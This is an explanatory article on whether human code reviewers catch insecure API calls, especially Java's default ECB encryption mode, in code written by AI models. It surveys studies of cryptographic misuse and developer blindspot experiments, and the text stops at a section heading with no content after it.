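# Whether expert human reviewers catch insecure API use in code written by AI models

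## What API misuse is and what a reviewer is asked to catch

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions that a programming language or library offers to programmers. A programmer who wants to encrypt a file, for example, calls an existing function and passes it the file and a key instead of writing an encryption algorithm. Such functions have rules for correct use, and a call that breaks these rules is an API misuse, even if the program still runs. Some misuses create a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break a system's security.

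Large language models now write much of the world's new software. Like human programmers, these models make some insecure API calls, and many organisations rely on a human reviewer to catch them before the code is used. In experiments with developers, general programming experience did not help participants notice risky calls, which casts doubt on that reliance. It is harder to say how far these findings apply to people who review model-generated code, and the answer depends on a few distinctions that are easy to miss.

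### How a call can work and still be insecure

*A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (Amann, Nguyen and Nadi, 2017) describes the rules of an API as constraints, for instance on the order of calls or the conditions for making one. Breaking them can lead to crashes, ordinary bugs or vulnerabilities. People tend to notice crashes and ordinary bugs. For example, a Java program that leaves out the last step of an encryption produces truncated output, and whoever tries to decrypt it will discover the problem. An insecure call, however, may give no sign of a problem until someone attacks it.

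The standard example is `strcpy`, a C function that copies text from one place in memory to another. It does not check whether the text fits, so text that is too long overwrites whatever lies next to the destination, and an attacker who controls the text can exploit this. The program works correctly when the input is short. In *API Blindspots*, Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) repeat the explanation of a developer who had missed this flaw in an earlier study. The developer said that people assume the function is fine because it belongs to the standard library, and "It's not called unsafe_strcpy() or anything".

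Oliveira and colleagues call this an API blindspot, which they define as a misconception, misunderstanding or oversight about an API function that leads a developer to break its recommended use and possibly introduce a vulnerability. The blindspot is the developer's, so one reader may miss a problem that is obvious to another. *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also uses "APIs with blindspots" as shorthand for functions known to cause them.

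### An example: asking Java for "AES"

AES is a widely used encryption algorithm. It works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a program that encrypts anything longer also needs a mode of operation, which is a rule for handling a sequence of blocks. The following Java fragment encrypts a message, decrypts it again and checks that the result matches:

```java
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES");

cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
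byte[] ciphertext = cipher.doFinal(message);

cipher.init(Cipher.DECRYPT_MODE, key);
byte[] recovered = cipher.doFinal(ciphertext);

assertArrayEquals(message, recovered);
```

The programmer has named an algorithm but no mode. According to Oracle's *Java Cryptography Architecture (JCA) Reference Guide*, the string can be either "algorithm/mode/padding" or just the algorithm, in which case the provider (the component that implements the cipher) uses its own defaults. With SunJCE, a provider that comes with Java, `"AES"` is equivalent to `"AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding"`. ECB (Electronic Codebook) encrypts each block separately, with the same key and nothing else.

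The fragment compiles because the compiler checks only that `getInstance` receives a string, not whether the string is a secure choice. `"AES"` is also a valid request when the program runs. This insecure default passes the test because decryption with the same key reverses the encryption. The test would fail if the programmer made the somewhat more careful choice of `"AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding"` and changed nothing else. CBC mode makes each encrypted block depend on the one before it, so it needs a starting value called an initialization vector. If the program supplies none, Java generates one for encryption but throws an exception at decryption, because the program has not passed the same value along.

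ECB reveals which blocks of data are repeated. If a clinic encrypts the list "asthma, diabetes, asthma" with each diagnosis filling one block, the first and third encrypted blocks are identical. Someone who steals the file without the key can't read the diagnoses but can see that the first and third patients share one. If the thief already knows the first patient's diagnosis, they now know the third's. A test would reveal this only if its author thought to encrypt repeated data and compare the output blocks, and an author who thought of that would probably have specified the mode.

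In *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A* (2022), the US standards agency NIST describes the use of ECB for confidential information as a severe vulnerability. NIST has since decided to approve the mode only where another of its standards or guidance documents specifically allows it. Oracle advises in its own guide that ECB "should not be used" for typical cryptographic purposes, although ECB remains the default.

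The line is hard to review because the flaw lies in something absent from the code. A reviewer has to know that the string has optional parts, that the provider defaults to ECB mode when they are omitted, and that ECB exposes repeated blocks. The reviewer also has to know what data the program will encrypt, since ECB works well for a single block, as Oracle points out. Defaults also vary among providers, so Oracle's *JDK Providers Documentation* recommends that programmers specify all three parts. Code that does this can still be insecure. The newer GCM mode, for example, is secure only if the program never reuses the same combination of key and initialization vector.

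### From pull request to approval

Code review is the manual inspection of source code by developers other than its author. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, describe its present form as asynchronous, tool-supported and change-based. This means reviewers choose when to review, and they read what a change adds and removes rather than the whole program.

On GitHub, a widely used platform for storing and sharing code, the review process starts when an author opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that others can examine before it is merged into the main version. The author or a colleague requests a review from particular people or teams, or GitHub automatically requests one from the designated owners of the affected files. Reviewers can comment on single lines and suggest exact replacements. Each reviewer then submits one of three decisions,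 which GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists as comment, approve and request changes. Administrators can block merging until a change has a set number of approvals.

Model-generated code goes through the same steps, with some extra rules. When someone asks Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, to write a pull request, that person's approval does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The other reviewer need not always be human, because since September 2026 administrators have been able to let Copilot's own approval count toward that number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default and still in public preview.

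This procedure includes no instruction to look for insecure API calls. An approval means that the change is ready to merge, and reviewers decide for themselves what that requires, such as a working feature, readable code, adequate tests, and perhaps security.

### Three tasks that studies often merge

Research on developers and insecure calls uses at least three different tasks, and a result on one does not automatically hold for the others.

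A developer asked to write a secure call gets an assignment such as "encrypt this file" and has to choose the functions and settings. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) describes Developer Observatory, a platform on which developers complete security-relevant programming assignments in the browser. Acar and colleagues used it to study how experience and the design of cryptographic libraries affect the security of the code developers write. Someone who writes a call from scratch has to look things up and may find a warning or copy a bad example, whereas a reviewer may read the finished line without doing either.

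Another task is to answer a question about a given call. Oliveira and colleagues showed developers short Java programs and asked how each would behave. One program changes a server's date by passing text to the operating system's command line. The right answer, out of five, was that it "might do more than change the date", since the text could contain further commands. The researchers did not tell participants that the study concerned security, but their scenario did ask participants to "review" the code. *API Blindspot Why Experienced Developers Write Vulnerable Code*, a poster by Rahman, Lin and colleagues on the same experiment, calls the exercise a code review task. Yet a multiple-choice question directs attention to the program's behaviour and shows the right answer among the options, so a random guess is right one time in five.

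The task closest to a reviewer's daily work is noticing an insecure call unprompted. The line `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` might be among 300 changed lines that add an invoice export, when nobody has asked about encryption. Catching it takes both knowledge and attention. A developer who can explain ECB's weakness when asked may still scroll past the line. A reviewer who doesn't know what the call does is more likely to miss the problem, but may still find the call suspicious and look it up.

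Survey answers about security in code review depend heavily on whether the question mentions it. Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 practitioners which issues they focus on in code review, and only 9 mentioned security. Once the researchers raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. Neither number measures behaviour, because people leave things out when answering open questions and tend to agree that they do what they ought to do. Braz and Bacchelli suspect that reviewers assess security less often than they report.

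### Three kinds of expertise

"Experienced reviewer" is just as loose a phrase. It can refer to years of programming, familiarity with the particular API, or security practice, meaning training in vulnerabilities or regular work finding and fixing them. Reviewers often have one kind of experience without the others. A developer with twenty years of web programming may never have used Java's encryption functions. A colleague may use them every week, always copying the same line from an old project, without ever having heard that the call is weak. A security tester three years out of university may spot the weakness at once.

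What a study measured therefore matters. Oliveira and colleagues recorded participants' years of programming, skill in Java and a technical score based on their self-rated knowledge of 17 concepts and technologies. These included cryptography but also databases and file compression, so the score mainly measures general expertise. Participants separately rated their familiarity with the functions in each puzzle from 1 to 10. Security practice is probably the scarcest of the three among working reviewers. Two-thirds of Braz and Bacchelli's respondents said their companies provide no security training, and the difficulty respondents named most often was a lack of training and knowledge.

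### How studies measure success

The simplest measure is the detection rate, the share of reviewers who report a flaw that is present. If 40 reviewers examine a pull request containing the AES flaw and 10 report it, the detection rate is 25%. This rate can mislead on its own, because a reviewer who objects to every line will detect every flaw. Researchers therefore also count false alarms, which are reports of a flaw that isn't there. If 40 other reviewers examine a version with sound encryption and 4 report an encryption flaw, the false alarm rate is 10%.

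To compare groups, many studies use the odds ratio. The odds of detection are the number of reviewers who find the flaw divided by the number who miss it, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. A value of 1 means no difference. Suppose researchers give half of their reviewers a security instruction, that is, tell them beforehand to look for security problems (the figures are invented):

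| Group | Found the flaw | Missed it | Detection rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 10 | 30 | 25% | 0.33 |
| Security instruction | 20 | 20 | 50% | 1.00 |

When the detection rate doubles from 25% to 50%, the odds of detection rise from 0.33 to 1.00, so the odds ratio is 3. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the detection rates when detection is rare (a rise from 2% to 4% gives an odds ratio of about 2.04), but the two differ widely when detection is common.

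A finding of no effect needs careful interpretation when the sample is small. If 10 of 40 junior reviewers and 13 of 40 senior reviewers find a flaw, the odds ratio is about 1.4, and the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.5 to 3.8, so seniority might halve the odds of detection or nearly quadruple them. Such a result does not establish whether experience helps.

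### The inference under examination

Brun and colleagues extend their findings on developers to code review themselves. Since professional experience did not improve participants' reasoning about risky calls, they argue, it is not enough to make sure that at least one experienced developer reviews all production code. Their experiments used short programs that the researchers had designed. To reach model-generated code, the argument needs a further premise about what models write. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

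1. Developers overlook risky API calls. The evidence here comes from counts of misuse in existing software and from experiments in which developers reason about a given call.
2. Experience does not help them. The reasoning experiments measured experience directly, and some review experiments recorded it as well.
3. Reviewers are developers, so they will overlook the same calls. This step moves from answering a question to noticing a flaw unprompted, and the relevant evidence is experiments in which people review code containing a planted vulnerability, a flaw that researchers put there to see who finds it.
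4. Coding models produce such calls. Audits of model-generated code bear on this, among them the one by Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, who looked for insecure encryption modes and other misuses in Java programs that compile.
5. Therefore expert review will miss the risky calls in model-generated code. Field studies of real pull requests come closest to testing this conclusion. Experiments on trust matter too, because reviewers may read code differently when they believe that a model wrote it.

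## How often developers misuse cryptographic calls, and why

The oldest evidence that developers overlook risky calls comes from counting such calls in finished software. Most of these counts concern cryptography, probably because its rules are easy to write down. Given a list of rules, researchers can check thousands of programs for violations with a static analyser, a program that searches code for known error patterns without running it.

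### Counts in released software

The best-known count is by Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*. They downloaded 145,095 apps from Google Play, the official Android app store, between May and July 2012. About one in ten used cryptographic functions, and their analyser, CryptoLint, finished its work on 11,748 of these. It found that 10,327 of them, or 88%, broke at least one of six rules:

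| Rule | Why breaking it is insecure | Apps breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not encrypt in ECB mode | Repeated blocks of data show up in the output | 7,656 |
| Do not use a constant encryption key | Anyone who unpacks the app can read the key | 3,644 |
| Do not use a constant initialization vector in CBC mode | Identical messages produce identical output | 1,932 |
| Do not use fewer than 1,000 iterations when turning a password into a key | Guessing the password becomes cheaper | 1,636 |
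| Do not start a secure random number generator from a constant | Its output, which may include keys, becomes predictable | 1,629 |
| Do not use a constant salt (a value mixed into a password before processing) | An attacker can prepare guesses in advance | 1,574 |

The most common cause was the ECB default described in the previous section, which Android also used. It affected 5,656 apps, nearly half the sample. Another 2,000 apps specified ECB explicitly.

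The 88% refers only to apps that used cryptography and that CryptoLint could analyse, about 8% of all the apps the researchers downloaded. Breaking a rule doesn't always make an app exploitable, so Egele and colleagues examined several apps by hand. One, a game with at least 50 million installations, encrypted its network traffic with a constant key. They could read the traffic using the key that CryptoLint had recovered from the app.

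They also followed an open-source password manager through two years of changes. Its developer began with ECB mode, then switched to CBC with a constant initialization vector, and later generated the vectors at random, but with Java's ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one. The developer was clearly trying to improve the encryption, and did, but each of these versions contained a misuse.

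In *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014) classified 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities published between January 2011 and May 2014 in the CVE database, a public catalogue of security flaws. Only 17% were in cryptographic libraries. The other 83%, or 223 vulnerabilities, were in applications, and Lazar and colleagues describe these as misuses of the libraries.

That description is too broad for the question here. In 79 of the 223 cases, the application sent, stored or logged sensitive data without encrypting it at all, so the developers had not misused a cryptographic call. Excluding these cases leaves 144 vulnerabilities, or 54% of the total. They include 42 cases of inadequate checks on a server's certificate (the file that proves its identity), 35 of weak ciphers and 25 of keys written into the code. A reviewer might catch both kinds of error, but a weak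 cipher is visible in the code, while catching unencrypted storage requires noticing that something is missing.

Lazar and colleagues' figure is also a share of published flaws, not a rate of misuse, so it depends on which software people inspected and which problems they thought worth reporting.

### Newer counts and their false alarms

In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) collected 936 open-source Java projects developed mainly by company employees. Of the 210 that used cryptography, 185 (88.1%) contained at least one reported misuse. This nearly equals the 88% that Egele and colleagues found earlier, but the match is probably a coincidence. Wickert and colleagues' analyser, CogniCrypt, reports any departure from its descriptions of correct use, so it can flag many things that CryptoLint never checked, such as keeping a password in a Java string.

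Wickert and colleagues then closely read a random sample of 157 reports, a step most earlier studies had skipped. They could not decide about 31, usually because the report was too cryptic. They confirmed 93 of the other 126, or 74%. Some false alarms came from mistakes in CogniCrypt's rules, such as a misspelled name that led it to reject a secure setting.

Even a correct report may not matter if the code isn't used for security. MD5, an old hash function that computes a short fingerprint of data, is unsafe for passwords because attackers can test guesses against it quickly. One project in the sample used MD5 only to check whether the program had accidentally changed a list of numbers, but CogniCrypt could not distinguish this from a security use. Nearly a quarter of the sampled reports about Java's hashing class concerned code with no security purpose.

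Other detectors have done worse. In *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran CryptoGuard on 3,489 open-source Android apps. It raised 972 alarms about constant keys or passwords, and they traced 599 of these (62%) to a bug in how it followed values through a program. The same bug caused 95% of its alarms about too few iterations.

Detection rules also go out of date. CryptoGuard reported 81 apps for seeding a random number generator with a constant, but 15 of them ran only on Android 7 or later, where a constant seed does not make the output predictable. This criticism does not apply to Egele and colleagues' count, because their apps date from a time when a constant seed did make the output predictable.

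The measured rate of misuse can vary widely with the choice of tool. Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, ran four detectors on the same 328 projects written in Go, a language common in server software. CodeQL flagged 28.4% of the projects, Gopher 50.0%, Gosec 84.5% and Snyk Code 92.7%. Part of the gap arose because Gopher failed to run on 75 projects and CodeQL on 27. The tools also use different definitions of misuse. For insecure random numbers, Gosec produced 2,517 reports, Snyk Code 17, CodeQL 14 and Gopher none. Only 1.3% of the places reported by any tool were reported by all four.

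Some recent studies count findings without giving the share of programs affected. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications*, report 12,975 findings in 507 Android apps that control robots, drones and wearable devices. The average of about 26 findings per app is misleading because a small group of apps produced a disproportionate number of them. Security analysts checked 244 of the findings and confirmed 197 (81%).

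Estimating how often a misuse leaves an app open to attack is even harder. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* describes one attempt, in which researchers reverse-engineered 28 apps they had tested with the detector Crylogger. They found 14 open to attack, although some of the attacks would first require extra privileges on the phone.

Cryptographic misuse is common by all of these measures, and most of the reported misuses that people checked by hand in the Java projects and the robot apps were real. But the percentage of programs affected depends heavily on the detector, so 88% is better read as "most, under these rules" than as a measurement of how often developers misuse cryptographic calls.

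### Why developers make these mistakes

Counts can't explain why a developer wrote an insecure call. For that, researchers have read developers' questions, surveyed them and watched what they write.

In *Jumping Through Hoops*, Nadi, Krüger and colleagues (2016) combined several of these methods. They analysed 100 public code repositories and the 100 most-viewed questions about Java cryptography on the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, and surveyed 48 developers in two rounds. Seven of the questions were unrelated to cryptography. In 53 of the other 93 (57%), the asker seemed to know roughly which algorithm to use but not how to implement it with the API. In another 26 (28%), the asker lacked knowledge of cryptography or did not know which library to use. Three people, for example, had confused encryption with hashing, and one of them wanted to decrypt a hash, which is impossible by design.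 The remaining 14 questions were about set-up problems.

The surveyed developers were fairly confident that they could choose the right concept, such as encryption or a digital signature. They found the APIs too low-level and wanted functions that matched whole tasks.

These proportions are rough because the two researchers who sorted the questions by obstacle agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. The choice of source is a bigger limitation, since people go to Stack Overflow when something doesn't work, and a developer who unknowingly uses the default ECB mode sees no error to ask about. The questions are therefore probably better evidence of mistakes that cause visible errors than of mistakes that don't, which a reviewer has to catch.

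Developers sometimes create a silent security flaw while fixing a visible error, because the quickest way to remove an error message can be to switch off a protection. Meng, Nagy and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, read 503 Stack Overflow discussions about Java security and found several where the accepted answer recommended this. For instance, developers whose programs rejected a server's certificate learned how to accept every certificate, which removes the protection against impostors. The 17 discussions they list as containing insecure advice had 622,922 views by August 2017. They conclude that developers who can't manage both may put getting code to run ahead of security.

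*You Get Where You're Looking For* (Acar et al., 2016) tested experimentally how developers' information sources affect the security of their code. In the study, 54 Android developers, both students and professionals, wrote security-related code under time pressure. Some could consult only Stack Overflow, some only the official documentation and some only books, while the rest chose freely. The Stack Overflow group wrote significantly less secure code than the groups with documentation or books, but the documentation group produced significantly less working code. A developer with a deadline may therefore have a good reason to choose Stack Overflow, even though the resulting code is less secure.

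A better-designed library might remove the need for advice. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) recruited 256 Python developers from GitHub to complete common encryption tasks with one of five libraries. Some of the libraries were deliberately simple and offered few settings, which helped because it left developers fewer chances to choose an insecure one. But participants with simple libraries still struggled when the library had poor documentation, too few examples or no secure way to store a key. With the more complicated libraries, good documentation and examples helped participants write working code but didn't make that code more secure.

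Developers may leave out security protection simply because the task didn't include it. Naiakshina and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, had 20 computer science students write the part of a web application that stores users' passwords. They told half of the students to store the passwords securely. None of the other students did so, and they commonly explained afterwards that they would have for a real company. The researchers later gave a similar task to freelance developers hired online, who also generally needed to be told. Because the samples were small and the first consisted entirely of students, these studies are weak evidence of how often this happens at work. Review experiments have tested whether a security instruction has a similar effect on reviewers.

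Other insecure calls look more like compromises. Li and colleagues found that apps for controlling robots often contained constant keys because the owner sets up the robot without an internet connection, which makes it hard to exchange keys in the usual ways. Some apps sent live video unencrypted, apparently to avoid delay. The researchers inferred these motives from the code without interviewing the developers, so some of the decisions may have been less deliberate than they appear. But if a developer knowingly accepted the risk, a reviewer who pointed out the insecure call would be telling them something they already knew.

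### Experience and misplaced confidence

In another experiment, Acar and colleagues gave 307 GitHub users the same three security-related programming tasks to learn what kind of developer writes secure code. According to *Common Misuses of Python Crypto APIs in the Wild*, 68.5% of the professional developers among them wrote a secure solution. Acar and colleagues' own report, *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users* (2017), found that participants with more years of experience did better on both functionality and security. It found no statistically significant difference between professionals and others, or between people with and without a security background.

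Experience appeared to help in Acar and colleagues' experiment, where developers wrote the code themselves. Oliveira and colleagues, and later Brun and colleagues, found no benefit from experience when developers reasoned about a call somebody else had written. Experienced programmers may be better at finding and adapting good examples, which would help them write a call but not judge one. None of these studies tested that explanation, and Acar and colleagues measured experience differently from the other two groups. The lack of a clear benefit from a security background is also surprising, but participants reported their own backgrounds, and "background" can mean anything from one university course to a career.

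Participants' beliefs about their own code may matter more for review. In the library experiment, Acar and colleagues asked participants whether they thought their solutions were secure. In about 20% of working solutions (not 20% of participants), the participant wrongly believed the code was secure. In these cases, the participant had finished the task, had thought about security at least when answering the question, and saw nothing wrong. Rereading the code would probably not have helped, but a second reader who did not share the misconception might have caught the problem.

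### What released misuse can say about review

Every misuse in the counts got past whatever checks its developers had in place. This is weak evidence about reviewers, because the counts rarely indicate whether anyone except the author read the code. Apps from Google Play come without their review history, and many of them may have had a single developer and no reviewer.

These counts include only the insecure calls left in released products, so even a complete history of approvals would not be enough to calculate a detection rate from them. If 10 remain in a product, reviewers may have removed 90 others before release, or none.

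The app's reviewers never saw some of the surviving calls. Chen and colleagues note that most misuse alarms come from third-party libraries, which the app's developers did not write. A reviewer who approves a new library version may see only a changed version number. Other calls may have been acceptable when someone approved them. For example, the hash function SHA-1 was once standard but is now insecure for many purposes, and Wickert and colleagues observed that projects had not always updated such choices.

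Developers also keep some misuses because they consider them harmless. Wickert and colleagues reported 55 confirmed misuses to the projects and received replies about 22. In 15 cases the maintainers saw nothing that needed fixing, for example because the code only produced test data or never reached customers. One project fixed the problem. Maintainers have an interest in avoiding extra work, and some may have been wrong, but they knew how the program used the call, which was information the detector lacked. A reviewer who approves code containing a reported misuse may therefore have noticed it and judged it harmless.

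Some of the causes of misuse also affect reviewers. An unclear API is just as unclear to a reviewer, a hidden default stays hidden, and poor documentation hinders a reviewer who tries to look up the call. Reviewers usually do not face the pressure to get code running, because the code they receive already runs. This could leave them more attention for security, or it could make the code look finished. The experiments on writing code do not show which happens, because none of their participants reviewed code.

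These figures are also hard to compare with those for coding models. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) found vulnerabilities in 57% of the model-written programs that compiled. That is lower than the 88% for Android apps, but those programs were short answers to a single request, whereas an app can contain many cryptographic calls and is counted if even one is wrong. If a developer gets each call wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a program with one call has a 10% chance of containing a misuse, while an app with 20 calls has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. To compare people with models, researchers would have to give them the same tasks and check the results against the same rules.

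## Experiments on reasoning about calls with hidden risks

Misuses in released software don't show whether other developers would have recognised the insecure call, but researchers can test this by showing many developers the same call and asking what it does. The claim that experience does not protect developers from risky calls comes from a few such experiments.

### Why a developer might overlook a familiar risk

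The experiments grew out of a theory in *Vulnerabilities as Blind Spots in Developer's Heuristic-Based Decision-Making Processes* (Cappos, Zhuang and colleagues, 2014). The paper proposed that vulnerabilities arise from developers' heuristics, which are mental shortcuts for making decisions without using all the available information. People need these shortcuts because they can keep only a few things in mind at once, and the shortcuts usually work. For example, a developer writing a search box thinks about what users normally type, because the feature has to handle it, but may not consider what an attacker could type. Developers can therefore overlook a security flaw even if they could explain it in an exam.

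The more usual explanation is that developers lack security education. If shortcuts are to blame instead, a reminder should help even when it teaches nothing new. Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues (2014), in *It's the Psychology Stupid*, tested this on 47 people, 60% of them developers in industry. Participants believed the study was about how developers think in general. They worked through six short programs in random order, each containing a vulnerability. For the first two, the researchers asked only what the code did and how to modify it, without hinting at a problem. For the next two, they also asked whether the code could produce unexpected results. For the last two, they said the code had a security flaw and asked participants to find it.

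At least two graders scored each answer from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.31 without a hint, 0.90 with the question about unexpected results and 1.10 with the explicit warning. Afterwards, 39 of the 47 participants said the warning had changed their approach. Twenty-five participants knew about a vulnerability but had not connected it with the program in front of them.

NYU Polytechnic School of Engineering's *NSF Supports Researchers' Use of Psychology to Detect Software Vulnerabilities* describes this work as a pilot study, and it has some typical weaknesses of one. The warnings always came late in the session, so practice or growing suspicion may account for part of the improvement. Participants who got no hint had to volunteer any flaw they noticed, while the others answered a question about it. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests suggest that the comparison between conditions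 used about 20 people instead of 47.

Participants who knew that a program contained a security flaw still earned only slightly more than half marks. Many of them could not find or explain the flaw, so shortcuts do not fully explain the low scores either. Scores averaged 1.27 for SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which a user's text becomes part of a database command, but only 0.37 for a then little-known flaw in how Python checked the identity of a server. Participants who were familiar with more of the vulnerabilities tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.4). A reminder seems to help mainly people who already know enough to act on it.

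### The Java and Python experiments

The later experiments left out the reminders. Oliveira and colleagues recruited 109 Java developers for their 2018 study, 70 of them professionals and 39 students. Brun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 129 Python developers, 91 of them professionals. Both teams told participants that the study was about how developers interpret and reason about code, and did not mention security.

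Each participant received six puzzles, four of which contained a call with a known blindspot. The Java puzzles came from a pool of 24, which the researchers divided into four fixed sets, so about 27 people answered each puzzle. The Python pool had 22 puzzles. Each puzzle had a short scenario, a small program, and two questions about what the program does, one open and one multiple-choice. The reported accuracy is for the multiple-choice question. Brun and colleagues allowed participants to look things up, as they could at work, and nobody reported running the code.

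The puzzle about changing a server's date shows what this involved. The scenario describes a method called `setDate`, which takes a date as text, tries to set the server's date and returns true if it succeeds. In condensed form, the code is:

```java
static boolean setDate(String date) throws Exception {
    Process p = Runtime.getRuntime().exec("CMD /C DATE " + date);
    return p.waitFor() == 0;
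}
```

The `exec` call starts another program, here the Windows command line, and `CMD /C` makes it carry out whatever text follows. The method then waits for the command to finish and checks whether it reported an error. Participants had to decide what could happen if someone passed arbitrary text to the method:

- (a) Text in the wrong format causes an exception.
- (b) The method cannot change the date.
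- (c) The method might do more than change the date.
- (d) The code misinterprets the value that `waitFor` returns.
- (e) The web application crashes.

The correct answer is (c). The method doesn't check that the text is a date, and `&&` joins two commands on the Windows command line, so the text `10-12-2015 && shutdown /s` sets the date and then shuts down the server. Answer (a) is tempting to readers who assume that something enforces the day-month-year format described in the scenario.

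A participant who understands `exec` still has to imagine a caller sending something other than a date. The theory of heuristics predicts that people will skip this step, but here answer (c) reveals that a caller could do this.

### How much the hidden risks mattered

Participants did worse on puzzles with a blindspot in both languages:

| Language | Correct without a blindspot | Correct with a blindspot | Odds ratio |
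|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 46% | 29% | 0.44 |
| Python | 74% | 36% | 0.17 |

The odds ratios are slightly lower than the 0.48 and 0.20 that the percentages alone would give, because the statistical models account for some participants being better at the puzzles in general. The 95% confidence interval for Java runs from 0.31 to 0.63, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. The three puzzles that the researchers printed with their answers, one in Java and two in Python, each have five options. If the others did too, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, not far below the 29% for Java. If everyone either knew the answer or picked one at random, only about 11% of the answers to Java blindspot puzzles, and about 20% of those to Python ones, would reflect knowledge.

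However, people who miss a risk probably don't answer at random. Ivory, Towse and colleagues, who reused some of the Python puzzles in *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (2026), point out that one of the wrong answers will appeal to participants who miss the blindspot. Such participants would be right less than 20% of the time, so the share who recognised the risk would be closer to the reported 29% and 36%.

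Participants got more than half of the harmless Java puzzles wrong, although those puzzles had no hidden risk to miss. Some of the wrong answers to blindspot puzzles must therefore also come from people who misunderstood the program, so the results don't show that Java developers overlook 71% of risky calls. The researchers also chose calls already known to cause trouble, so the puzzles are not a representative sample of the calls in ordinary programs.

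The gap between the two kinds of puzzle is a better measure of the effect of a hidden risk, but the multiple-choice questions about blindspot puzzles may just have been harder. They concerned behaviour relevant to security, while those about harmless puzzles concerned ordinary functionality. Unfamiliar functions are a less likely explanation for the gap in Java, because six of the eight harmless puzzles used the same function as a blindspot puzzle, but in code that followed the rules.

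Participants apparently did not notice the difference. After each puzzle, they rated its difficulty and clarity, their familiarity with its functions and their confidence in their answer, all on a scale from 1 to 10. Java participants' confidence was on average 0.11 points lower when there was a blindspot, with an interval from 0.36 lower to 0.15 higher. The Python ratings showed no significant difference either. If the same is true of reviewers, a risky call will feel no harder to understand than a safe one, so they will often have no particular reason to look it up.

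### Cryptographic calls

The researchers sorted the puzzles into three categories: input and output (such as reading files), cryptography, and text handling, which included `setDate` and database queries. In Java, blindspots lowered accuracy only for input and output. In Python, they lowered it in all three categories, but least for cryptography.

At first sight this is reassuring about cryptography, the subject of most counts of misuse. But the odds ratios that Oliveira and colleagues published make the Java result look different. If the odds of a correct answer to a harmless input and output puzzle are set at 1, the others work out as follows:

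| Kind of call | Odds without a blindspot | Odds with a blindspot |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Cryptography | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Text handling | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Participants did poorly on cryptography and text handling even when the code was harmless, which left less room for a blindspot to lower their scores. The Java pool also contained only two harmless cryptography puzzles and one harmless text puzzle, each answered by about 27 people. If that text puzzle was confusing, that alone could have hidden an effect of blindspots in that category. Oliveira and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

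There is a further problem for anyone interested in insecure encryption. The four Java cryptography puzzles with a blindspot concerned these mistakes:

- leaving out the final step of an encryption
- calling the wrong version of that final step
- not asking how much space the output needs
- not closing an encrypted output stream

Each mistake corrupts the encrypted data, so people usually discover it when they try to decrypt the data. None of the four puzzles involved ECB mode, MD5, a constant key or any other weak choice that works normally. A developer who knew Java's encryption functions well could have solved all four without knowing which algorithms are insecure. The Java experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether developers would recognise the problem in `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`.

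### Simple and complex code

Reviewers might overlook more in complicated code. The researchers therefore measured each puzzle's cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through its code. A program without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` statement or loop typically adds 1. They classified the puzzles' complexity as low (1 or 2), medium (3 or 4) or high (5 or more).

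The Java results fit the expectation. At low complexity, participants did no worse on puzzles with a blindspot than on harmless ones, and the odds ratio of 1.72 slightly favors the blindspot puzzles. The ratio falls to about 0.5 at medium complexity and 0.03 at high complexity. But the gap widened partly because the harmless puzzles became easier. The odds of solving a harmless puzzle were nearly seven times as high at high complexity as at low complexity. More branches would not normally make a program easier to understand, so the complex puzzles probably differed from the simple ones in other ways.

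Python showed the opposite pattern. The gap was very large for simple puzzles, small for medium ones and absent for complex ones. Brun and colleagues speculate that Python developers take less care when code looks easy. Their abstract reverses the two languages, describing Python developers as less likely to notice potential vulnerabilities in complex code and Java developers as more careless with simple code. The pattern described here comes from the results and discussion sections, which agree with each other.

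Neither pattern is reliable enough to predict where reviewers will fail. Only three of the 22 Python puzzles had high complexity, and the classification of the other 19 is uncertain. Brun and colleagues' 2021 preprint lists 8 as low and 11 as medium, while the journal version lists 12 and 7. Moving four puzzles to another category should have changed the test results, yet they are identical to the last digit in both versions. Either one set of counts is a misprint or the researchers did not repeat the analysis. The percentages of correct answers and the results on experience are also the same in both versions, but they do not depend on the complexity categories.

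### The test of experience

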